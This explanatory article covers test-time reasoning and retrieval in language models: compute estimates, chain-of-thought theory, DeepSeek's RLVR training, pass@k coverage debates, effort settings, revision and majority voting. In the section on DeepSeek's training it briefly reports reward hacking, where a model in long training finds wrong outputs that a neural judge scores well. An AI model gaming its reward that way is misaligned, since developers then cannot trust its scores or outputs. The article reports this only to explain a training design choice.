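# Test-time reasoning and retrieval in language models

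## What does it mean to compute at the time of answering?

Test-time compute is the computation that a trained language model uses to produce an answer. Until about 2024, most developers and researchers thought a model's abilities came from its training, and treated answering as a small running cost. Developers now let a model work on one question for minutes or hours. The model may write pages of reasoning before it replies, or search the web and read what it finds. The quality of its answer depends partly on how much of this work the user pays for.

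### How a model produces an answer

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs, called forward passes. Nearly all current models are transformers, which send the text through a fixed stack of layers on each pass. Each layer uses an operation called attention to draw in information from earlier positions in the text, then transforms every position separately.

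Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable. In post-training, developers use example conversations, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers to make the model follow instructions. They also produce reasoning models at this stage. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace working through the task step by step. Researchers call this trace a chain of thought. After post-training, the weights normally stay fixed. The knowledge a model can state from its weights alone, called parametric knowledge, is only as recent as its training data.

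Anything else that influences the answer has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The window holds the question, any documents, and everything the model has written so far. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a window of one million tokens and can write up to 128,000 tokens in a single response.

### What an answer costs

Two approximations give the scale of the computation. The derivation in *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, is short. During a forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N arithmetic operations (FLOP) for each token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. That costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because the algorithm needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each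 layer. The total is 6N per training token. Hence:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- answering compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Both figures come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and researchers still use them. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) applies the factor of 6 to training runs, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the factor of 2 to reasoning models.

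Training a hypothetical but realistic model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A plain answer of 500 tokens takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOP. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer takes 41 times as much compute, but it would still take about 2.2 billion such answers to equal the training run. The number of parameters cancels out of this comparison, so a model of any size has used more compute for answering than for training once it has processed more than three tokens for every token it trained on.

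In a mixture-of-experts model, the approximations should count only the weights used to process each token. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. The approximations also become less accurate as the context grows. Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula for a forward pass is 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. They dropped the second term from their estimates of training compute because it was small at their context length of 1,024 tokens. Relative to 2N, it equals the context length divided by twelve times the width. For a model of width 12,288, that is about 14 per cent at 20,000 tokens, but at a million tokens the second term is nearly seven times the first. Many recent designs therefore use forms of attention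 that need less computation.

### Why written steps help

Each extra token of reasoning adds another 2N operations, and writing out the reasoning also lets a model take more dependent steps than one forward pass allows. Within a pass the layers run one after another, so their number limits how many such steps the model can take before it produces a token. Suppose a question describes five cups, a ball under one of them and a long list of swaps, and asks where the ball ends up. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, so a model that answers at once has to work through the entire list in one pass. If it writes down the order of the cups after each swap, each pass has to handle only one swap, because the previous order is already in the context.

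Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a general version of this. Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those a logic circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers however long the input. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained transformers on four tasks. Shallow models managed modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel. Theorists believe the other three are inherently sequential: composing permutations (the cup problem), repeated squaring and evaluating a logic circuit. On these, models without a chain of thought needed great depth or failed, while models with one succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

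How much a transformer gains from working through intermediate steps before answering depends on the number of steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from simple problems, such as checking whether two points in a network are connected, that standard transformers provably cannot solve in general if they answer immediately. A number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the input helps very little. If the number grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine (a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads), which is a clear new ability under standard conjectures about computational complexity.

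Researchers have tested whether extra computation is enough by itself, whatever the tokens contain, by padding the input with meaningless filler. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) treats filler as a way of making the computation wider. Filler adds power and takes little extra time because the model can process it all in parallel, but it remains strictly weaker than a chain of thought. In one earlier experiment, replacing reasoning tokens with dots made performance worse. Filler lacks the saved intermediate results that later steps can build on. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024), which replaces words with denser vectors, gives an intuitive estimate of how much these results help. If each pass through L layers can store its result for the next pass to use, a task that needs D dependent steps takes about D/L extra tokens. Reasoning written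 in ordinary words takes more tokens because words carry far less information than such vectors.

Older proofs that chain-of-thought transformers can run any algorithm relied on the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that has to move along a tape to reach its memory. Under those proofs, a program of t steps could need on the order of t² tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to roughly t(log t)². For a million-step program, ignoring constant factors, that means hundreds of millions of tokens instead of a trillion, which is still far more than a million-token context window can hold.

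All of these theorems show that suitable weights exist for idealised transformers. They leave open whether training finds those weights, and most practical work has been on that question.

### From scaling laws to effort settings

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues showed that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power law when parameters, data and training compute grow. The trend held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and doubling the parameters cut the error by about 5 per cent. They advised using most of any new compute to train larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team working on a model called Chinchilla revised this advice, finding that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Both groups were studying the effects of compute used during training.

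Other work from the same years looked at the moment of answering. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in 2020: a system fetches documents and places them in the model's input before it answers. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user shows the model a few worked examples and it then writes out steps of its own. Other researchers soon found that the instruction "let's think step by step" was enough, and that even examples with faulty reasoning in them helped. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the form of the prompt matters at least as much as its content. (The faults were in the examples, so the finding does not show that a model can do without correct steps of its own.)

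These methods prompted models that had not been specially trained to reason. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model whose chain of thought it had improved with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, with one attempt per problem. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12 per cent. That gap does not isolate the effect of test-time compute, because o1 had also received training that GPT-4o lacked. Two charts provide better evidence, showing that o1's accuracy rises with further training and, separately, with more computation per answer. Both charts have logarithmic compute axes, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute used.

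The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and published its training method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. By mid-2026, as Raschka notes, reasoning was a standard part of new model releases, and users could usually choose how much reasoning the model did.

That choice is called reasoning effort. OpenAI offers settings from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some of them, and its GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none". According to Anthropic's developer guide *Effort*, Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels, and its reasoning is always on. Google also provides no way to turn reasoning off in Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. None of these settings fixes the amount of reasoning. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New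 Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes its levels as relative guidelines. An easy question and a hard one can therefore use very different amounts of reasoning at the same setting.

Users pay for reasoning that they mostly cannot read. OpenAI, for example, hides its models' reasoning tokens but bills them as output. It says the models usually generate between a few hundred and tens of thousands of these tokens, which also take up room in the context window. OpenAI advises developers to start by reserving at least 25,000 tokens, because if a model runs out of space while reasoning, the customer can be billed without getting a visible answer.

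### Reasoning and looking things up

While working on an answer, a model can reason over what is already in its weights and context, or it can retrieve information that is in neither. It can determine whether a large number is prime by reasoning alone, but it needs a source to report yesterday's election result, however long it reasons.

A language model needs other software to retrieve information. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an acting system as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, runs the tools, tracks the state of the task and calls the model again until the work is done. In the simplest form of RAG, the harness fetches documents once, before the model starts. A search agent controls when it searches, what it reads and when it stops, so reasoning and retrieval alternate within a single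 answer.

Under the 2N rule, a model does as much arithmetic to read a token of retrieved text as to write a token of its own reasoning. But it can read the retrieved tokens in parallel, while it has to write its reasoning one token at a time. The final answer can be wrong because the model reasoned badly from a sound document or because it reasoned correctly from a false one, and it may look equally confident in both cases.

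### Reliability and grounding

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct answers across repeated runs, different wordings and different tasks. An average score can hide differences in reliability. For example, two systems could both score 80 per cent on a test of 100 questions. One gets the same 80 questions right every time. The other has an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right on each attempt, so it answers a given question correctly five times in a row only about a third of the time. Users can learn which questions to avoid with the first system, but not with the second, because it can fail on any of them.

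When training determined most of what a model could do, it made sense to test the model once and expect the result to hold in use. Now the same weights can give different results when the effort setting, the harness or the documents in the context window change. What now determines the model's reliability, and how much of it still depends on training?

An answer is grounded to the extent that it depends on sources that someone supplied or the system retrieved. A correct statement with a link beside it may still be ungrounded, because the model may have produced the statement from parametric knowledge and attached a suitable page afterwards. Citation support (whether the cited page backs the claim) is therefore different from citation faithfulness (whether the model used that page to produce the claim). A reader can check support by opening the page, but it is much less clear that anyone,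 even the developer, can verify faithfulness, because it depends on what happened inside the system.

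## How do models learn to think longer?

A developer could teach a model to reason at length by paying people to write long chains of thought for it to imitate. This is slow, and according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the solutions people write often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers instead supply problems and an automatic way to check answers, and the model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek published enough about its training for outsiders to follow a single step of the method.

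### One training step

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had gone through pretraining only. Reinforcement learning alone turned it into a first reasoning model, R1-Zero. Each step of that training went as follows:

1. The software picks 32 questions with known answers. The prompt asks the model to write its reasoning first and its final answer second, each between set markers.
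2. The model writes 16 separate attempts at every question. The attempts differ because the software draws each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.
3. A program scores each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives 1 or 0. For code it runs the submitted program against test cases. A second score, with equal weight, rewards the required layout.
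4. The software compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question. The result is a number called the advantage.
5. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable.

The formula in step 4 is:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. Ignoring the layout score, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so a rare success moves the weights more than a common one. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

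DeepSeek tried using the content of the reasoning as a training signal, but Raschka notes that this did not help. The final method scores only the answer and the format, and every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. When a correct attempt includes a page-long detour, the update therefore reinforces the detour along with the rest.

DeepSeek calls the algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of similar size to predict from a partial answer how much reward the finished answer will earn. This is hard to predict for long reasoning, because the model may later discard what it has written so far. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. It also limits how much a single update can change the model, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

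The method depends on a reliable checker. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because a model in a long training run tends to find wrong outputs that score well, which is called reward hacking. It left mathematical proofs out of R1's training questions because their correctness was too hard to determine.

### What training did to R1-Zero

During training, R1-Zero's average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model's responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward contained no term for length. One likely reason is that attempts with more checking were correct more often. *e3* (2025), a study of how models learn to use extra tokens, attributes most of the growth to updates with negative advantages, which make wrong answers less probable.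 These updates lead the model to write longer responses and explore more within each one.

At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's reflections. In one example, the model broke off its algebra, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait.", and restarted the problem. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment" and presents it as evidence that the model developed such strategies by itself. The pretraining data, described in the appendix of *DeepSeek-R1*, makes the change less surprising. It contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many traces of reasoning, along with web pages of answers from OpenAI's models. According to the paper, this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

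The length limit mattered too. DeepSeek cut attempts off at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit for the last 2,200 steps. Accuracy and response length both jumped when the limit doubled.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of conversational chains of thought, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on examples. An early version scored 59.0 per cent on the AIME. The finished model scored 79.8 per cent, barely more than R1-Zero, but it was much better at following instructions and at general conversation. R1's chatty first-person reasoning comes from the conversational examples used at the start of training. Annotators rewrote R1-Zero's traces in that style because users found it more engaging, and DeepSeek warns that it may lead users to trust the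 model more than they should.

### How a model learns effort levels

R1-Zero's training gave it a single way of deciding how long to reason. A developer can offer low, medium and high effort settings by putting the level in the prompt during training and making the reward depend on it. The simplest version subtracts a penalty from the reward for every token, with a larger penalty at low effort.

Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per thousand tokens at low effort and 0.005 at high effort. The model attempts a problem four times. One attempt is correct and uses 2,000 tokens, another is correct and uses 10,000, and the other two are wrong and use 2,000 each.

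| Attempt | Advantage at low effort | Advantage at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +1.41 | +1.04 |
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | +0.47 | +0.96 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens (each) | −0.94 | −1.00 |

At low effort, the short solution gets three times as much reinforcement as the long one, while at high effort the two get nearly the same amount. A long correct attempt gets more reinforcement than a short wrong one at both levels, so the model also learns to write at length at low effort when a problem needs a long solution.

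Developers have used several methods to control how long a model reasons. In 2025, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model with a target length in the prompt and a penalty for missing it. Alibaba trained Qwen3 to switch its reasoning on and off by mixing examples with and without a chain of thought. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, a line in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message, sets the reasoning level. The top setting may also involve more than a longer chain of thought. According to Raschka, "Ultra" in GPT-5.6 Sol uses about the same effort as "Max" but speeds up the work with four subagents, which are additional copies of the model that work on parts of the task.

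### New abilities, or easier access to old ones?

R1-Zero's scores don't show whether training taught the model to solve new problems or made it more likely to produce solutions that its base model, the version before reinforcement learning, could already find on a lucky attempt.

Researchers try to separate these possibilities by giving both models many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called coverage and often written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 256.

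Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while coverage at 256 attempts fell. The team concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

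To check whether the base models had reached correct answers by guessing over so many attempts, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, they found at least one sound solution from the base model. Their evidence that the trained models' reasoning was already probable under the base model is more limited, since it comes from 16 responses to each of two AIME problems. Distillation, in which a model trains on the reasoning of a stronger one, did increase coverage at every number of attempts. The researchers limited their conclusion to current RLVR methods and left open whether much more training would change the result.

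*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises a theoretical argument for a limit: a model that learns only from its own samples cannot reinforce an answer to which it gives zero probability. In practice, language models give almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so the strict form of the limit rules out very little. The number of samples matters more, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. With 16 attempts per question, a problem that the model solves one time in a hundred produces at least one success in about 15 per cent of groups. If the model solves it one time in ten thousand, that falls to about one group in 625.

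#### The replies

In one reply, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) re-examined the measurements for nine public RLVR models, including four of the main examples in the 2025 study, at their usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Only one model showed a statistically supported lead over its base model with few attempts and a deficit with many, and none did once the analysis corrected for the number of tests. Token limits make the comparison less reliable, because unfinished answers count as wrong and base models give more rambling answers. With an 8,000-token limit, one base model hit the limit in 30.6 per cent of its answers, and its trained version, DeepScaleR, did so in 12.2 per cent. On the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR's lead never reversed at 8,000 tokens but clearly did at 32,000.

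The effect persisted under better measurement. On 1,060 competition problems that DeepScaleR had not trained on, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base models between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no supported loss. All four had started from models already trained on R1's reasoning, so these results are weak evidence about base models without that training. Yang also used reinforcement learning to train an ordinary small mathematics model in four ways. All four versions fell behind the original model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

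In the same experiments, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of the small models solved the first problem 105 times and never solved the second. Training improved results on hard problems on average. The loss in coverage came from the 2 to 3 per cent of problems on which the model settled on one wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. Giving it the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution did not help it solve most of these problems. Total coverage can therefore fall even when the model improves on many problems.

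*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why such losses build up. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its estimated coverage at 256 attempts is almost exactly 100 per cent. More training on that problem can hardly raise coverage, but it keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Averaged over two difficult benchmarks, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts, but it lost more problems than it gained. When the team updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, coverage rose above the base model's on difficult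 benchmarks. Because these groups of attempts contained no right answers to reinforce, the updates could only make wrong answers less likely. DeepSeek's formula would have given such groups no weight.

If the narrowing comes from what developers reward, they can change the reward. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) changed the training objective to match how a user will run the model. Their reinforcement-learning version for success in at least one of N attempts multiplies each update by N(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. This weight is large for problems the model rarely solves and close to zero for those it usually solves. They tested a corresponding weight in supervised training, where the model imitates given answers. With N = 64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 59.8 to 67.6 per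 cent, while single-attempt accuracy fell from 15.8 to 13.5 per cent. The experiment used only one model, with 7 billion parameters, but it shows that a developer may have to choose between a good first answer and a wide range of answers.

#### Looking inside the model

Studies of models' internal activity disagree about whether training forms anything new inside the model. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with a billion parameters through 13 saved stages of training. Its first-try accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. They planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at every stage, so the model had not come to represent errors more clearly. But accuracy rose by only three points, so there was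 little change to find. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, also rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, the opposite of the narrowing found in 2025. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end, along with many that training only strengthened. Such features are evidence that something new formed inside the model, but they do not show that it can solve problems its base model could not.

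#### What the base model can already reach

The most useful evidence comes from artificial tasks, where researchers control what the model knows beforehand. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR strengthens simple skills until the model can chain them into solutions that its base model never produced. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved only models that already reached a complete solution occasionally, and that mastering the separate skills was not enough. When the researchers first trained a model on examples of combining the skills, it began to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

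This explains results that seem to conflict. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that a long training run called ProRL kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, while the gains levelled off on others. A ProRL model was also one of the two small models that fell behind their base models on Yang's competition problems. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly holds that reinforcement learning mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what that model can do.

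On this evidence, RLVR can add abilities, but it builds them from what the model can already do. Repeated training can let a model solve harder problems, because a solution that was once rare becomes common and then serves as a step in a longer one. Nobody has shown how far this process goes in the largest models. The coverage experiments described here used open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

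### Thinking beyond the training budget

A model that has learned to reason for 30,000 tokens will not necessarily benefit from 300,000. According to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), some models improve with more computation per task only up to the largest amount they used per task in training, while others keep improving beyond it, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. The distinction also applies to other learned ways of using computation, such as dividing a task among many agents.

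Tillman sets the threshold, N, at the level where tasks using no more than N account for 99 per cent of all training compute. A method extrapolates if performance still rises when a task gets more than N. If N were instead the largest amount spent on any training task, a single unusual task could determine it. For example, if a developer spent 10¹⁷ FLOP (about 700,000 tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters) on every task but one, and 10²¹ on that one, N would be 10²¹ even though the model would have learned almost nothing from working at that level.

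Two quantities describe how well a model uses computation beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which gains stop. The slope is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicts. For example, suppose the trend below N predicts a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent at ten times N, but the model reaches 64. The slope is then 0.4. A slope of 1 would mean that the old trend continued, and a slope of 0 would mean that the extra computation brought no gain.

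Tillman places o1 and R1 in the group that stops improving at its training limit, and other tests of early open models suggest the same pattern. *e3* gave several of them up to 32,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, roughly one and a half to two times their training budgets, and found virtually no gain over 16,000. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) made models continue by adding "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. A model trained specially for this held up better than two alternatives through two, four and six extensions, then dipped at eight. One with more standard training got worse throughout.

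R1-Zero's jump at step 8,200 is harder to interpret. The model may have immediately made good use of the higher length limit, which would be a mild form of extrapolation, or the old limit may have been cutting off answers that were nearly complete.

Training can improve extrapolation. *e3* found that reinforcement learning improved extrapolation more than imitating long examples did, because reinforcement learning taught models to explore more within an answer. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) explicitly aims for extrapolation, training models on short stretches of reasoning to get gains over long ones. It counts any improvement beyond the fixed training budget as extrapolation. This test is slightly stricter than Tillman's, whose threshold can be below that budget.

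The evidence about the newest commercial models is weaker. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only within the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some domains, and expects better context management and teams of agents to extend it. In many cases, the ceiling could be extremely high or nonexistent. But outsiders cannot calculate N, because companies do not publish how much compute they used per training task. The o1 launch chart, which Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces, does not show where training stopped.

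Increased computation per task does not prove extrapolation either. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models may use more computation simply because people give them bigger tasks. A model that uses a hundred times as many tokens to write a whole program as to write a single function may use no more on each part. To show extrapolation, a developer would have to keep the task the same, raise the computation past N and find better results. If the results do improve, a safety evaluation that allows only a modest amount of computation could underestimate what the models can do.

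In all of these cases, training determines how much extra tokens improve a model's answer. Forcing a model to reason past the length it has learned to use can make its answers worse. The benefit also depends on the task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that the reasoning models learn through RLVR helps much less with general question answering than with problems that a program can check. R1 learned to reason mainly on mathematics, code, multiple-choice science and logic puzzles. It applies the same habits to contested questions of history, where it had no feedback from a checker on which reasoning was useful.

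## What are the ways to spend more computation on one answer?

Several methods use extra computation at the time of answering without changing the model's weights. The model can write a longer chain of thought. The software that runs it can also have it criticise and revise an answer, sample several answers and choose one, or compare unfinished solutions and continue only the promising ones.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies these methods by representing everything the model could write as a tree that forks at every token, with a complete answer at the end of each branch. A method can follow one branch further, collect many complete answers and choose among them, or compare branches before any of them ends. Methods that use the same number of tokens can fail for quite different reasons.

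### One longer chain of thought

A model trained with effort settings controls the length of its own reasoning. Developers can also control it from outside by budget forcing. When a model is about to stop, the software can extend its reasoning by blocking the marker that the model writes when it has finished thinking, or by adding "Wait". The software can also insert that marker early to make the model give its best answer so far. In the tests in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), accuracy kept rising to some extent after several forced extensions. But Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites work by Ghosal and colleagues (2025) in which a model pushed past its natural stopping point gave more varied and less accurate answers.

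A single chain of reasoning is easy to run, but its later steps depend on its earlier ones. If the model misreads the question in the chain's second sentence, it has to correct the error later in the same chain, because there is no other attempt to compare with.

### Critique and revision

In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model writes an answer, critiques it, and then uses the critique to write a new answer. It helped a good deal with tasks that people judge by preference, such as replying in a dialogue, but did almost nothing in mathematics, probably because the models were poor at finding their own errors. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reproduces the original mathematics figures, in which GPT-4 went from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1.

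Revision can also spoil an answer that was right. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

gain = (1 − p)r − pd

The gain from revision is positive only when p is below r / (r + d). If r and d stay the same, the gain falls as a model improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones that revision could make wrong.

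Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted repairs and losses for 29 open models that revised their answers without any new information. Two of the results show how the rule works:

| | Llama-3.1-70B, reading comprehension | Llama-3.1-8B, school arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (p) | 89.3% | 17.4% |
| Wrong answers repaired (r) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled (d) | 5.4% | 19.1% |
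| Revision helps if p is below | 87% | 65% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −1.1 | +25.5 |

Both models repaired the same share of their errors. The larger one spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers, but it had so many of them that it lost 159 and repaired only 122. (The smaller model's starting score is very low for this test. Zhang warns that token limits and the way a program extracts the answer can alter such counts, so some of its gain may not be real correction.)

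Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. On the reading test, Zhang tried five wordings of the request with 11 models, and every wording lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it the least, while wordings that pushed the model harder to switch answers added more errors than corrections. Zhang also trained small classifiers to predict from the first answer whether a revision was worth requesting. With one of them, Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.2 points on the reading test instead of losing 8.5. On a test of causal reasoning, another classifier blocked every useful revision, which eliminated a gain of 27.6 points. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records do not establish that all the questions were new to the classifiers.

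A model that rereads its own answer gains no new information. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which compares models with people on the same revision tasks, found that on questions with a definite answer, a model's revision behaves like answering again from scratch. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), however, models that can see their earlier answers tend to repeat them, and nobody has shown that off-the-shelf models produce better answers by revising than by making independent attempts. Test results, tool outputs or a trained critic can supply new information.

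### Several answers: coverage and selection

With independent attempts, the software asks the same question several times and picks one of the answers. By the coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, ten attempts that each succeed with probability p = 0.1 include at least one correct answer 65 per cent of the time. The user still receives only one answer, so:

final accuracy = coverage × chance of choosing a correct candidate when there is one

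Suppose ten attempts produce at least one correct answer for 65 per cent of questions. If the software picks a correct answer in 60 per cent of those cases, its overall accuracy is 39 per cent.

The coverage formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a test, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 10 per cent, but ten attempts cover only 45 per cent of the problems, and further attempts can never raise coverage above 50 per cent.

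*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how repeated sampling affects coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. The same tests selected the fixes and graded them, so 56 per cent is the result with perfect selection. A programmer with a new bug may have no such tests. On competition mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised a small Llama model's coverage from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. Over the same range, selecting an answer by majority vote or with a trained scoring model raised final accuracy only from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent, so these methods missed most of the new correct answers.

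### Majority voting

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting over chains of thought in 2022 and called it self-consistency. The method samples several chains, compares only their final answers and returns the most common one, so it needs no verifier.

Voting amplifies the model's tendency to be right or wrong on a question. If the model gets a yes-or-no question right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of five independent votes is right 68 per cent of the time. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time. When many answers are possible, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several others.

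This helps to explain why voting can raise accuracy on one mathematics exam and lower it on another. Voting raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME by almost nine points. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports a fall from 70.0 to 56.7 per cent on the 2025 exam and attributes it to problems on which most samples were wrong. The exam has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to four problems. Voting also works poorly for code, because two correct programs rarely have the same text, so their votes are split.

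How much the wrong votes scatter depends partly on whether the model reasons. Althoubi tested this with two Qwen3 models that can switch reasoning on and off using the same weights, sampling each problem eight times and measuring how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, reasoning raised this rate from 30 to 49 per cent for the larger model, and the rate rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. When wrong answers match more often, they are more likely to win the vote. But reasoning also made mistakes rarer, cutting the share of problems on which the model was right in fewer than half its attempts from 36.9 to 13.6 per cent. The two effects roughly cancelled on the mathematics set across the eight models tested. With or without reasoning, voting over eight answers closed about a quarter of the gap between single-attempt accuracy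 and a perfect score.

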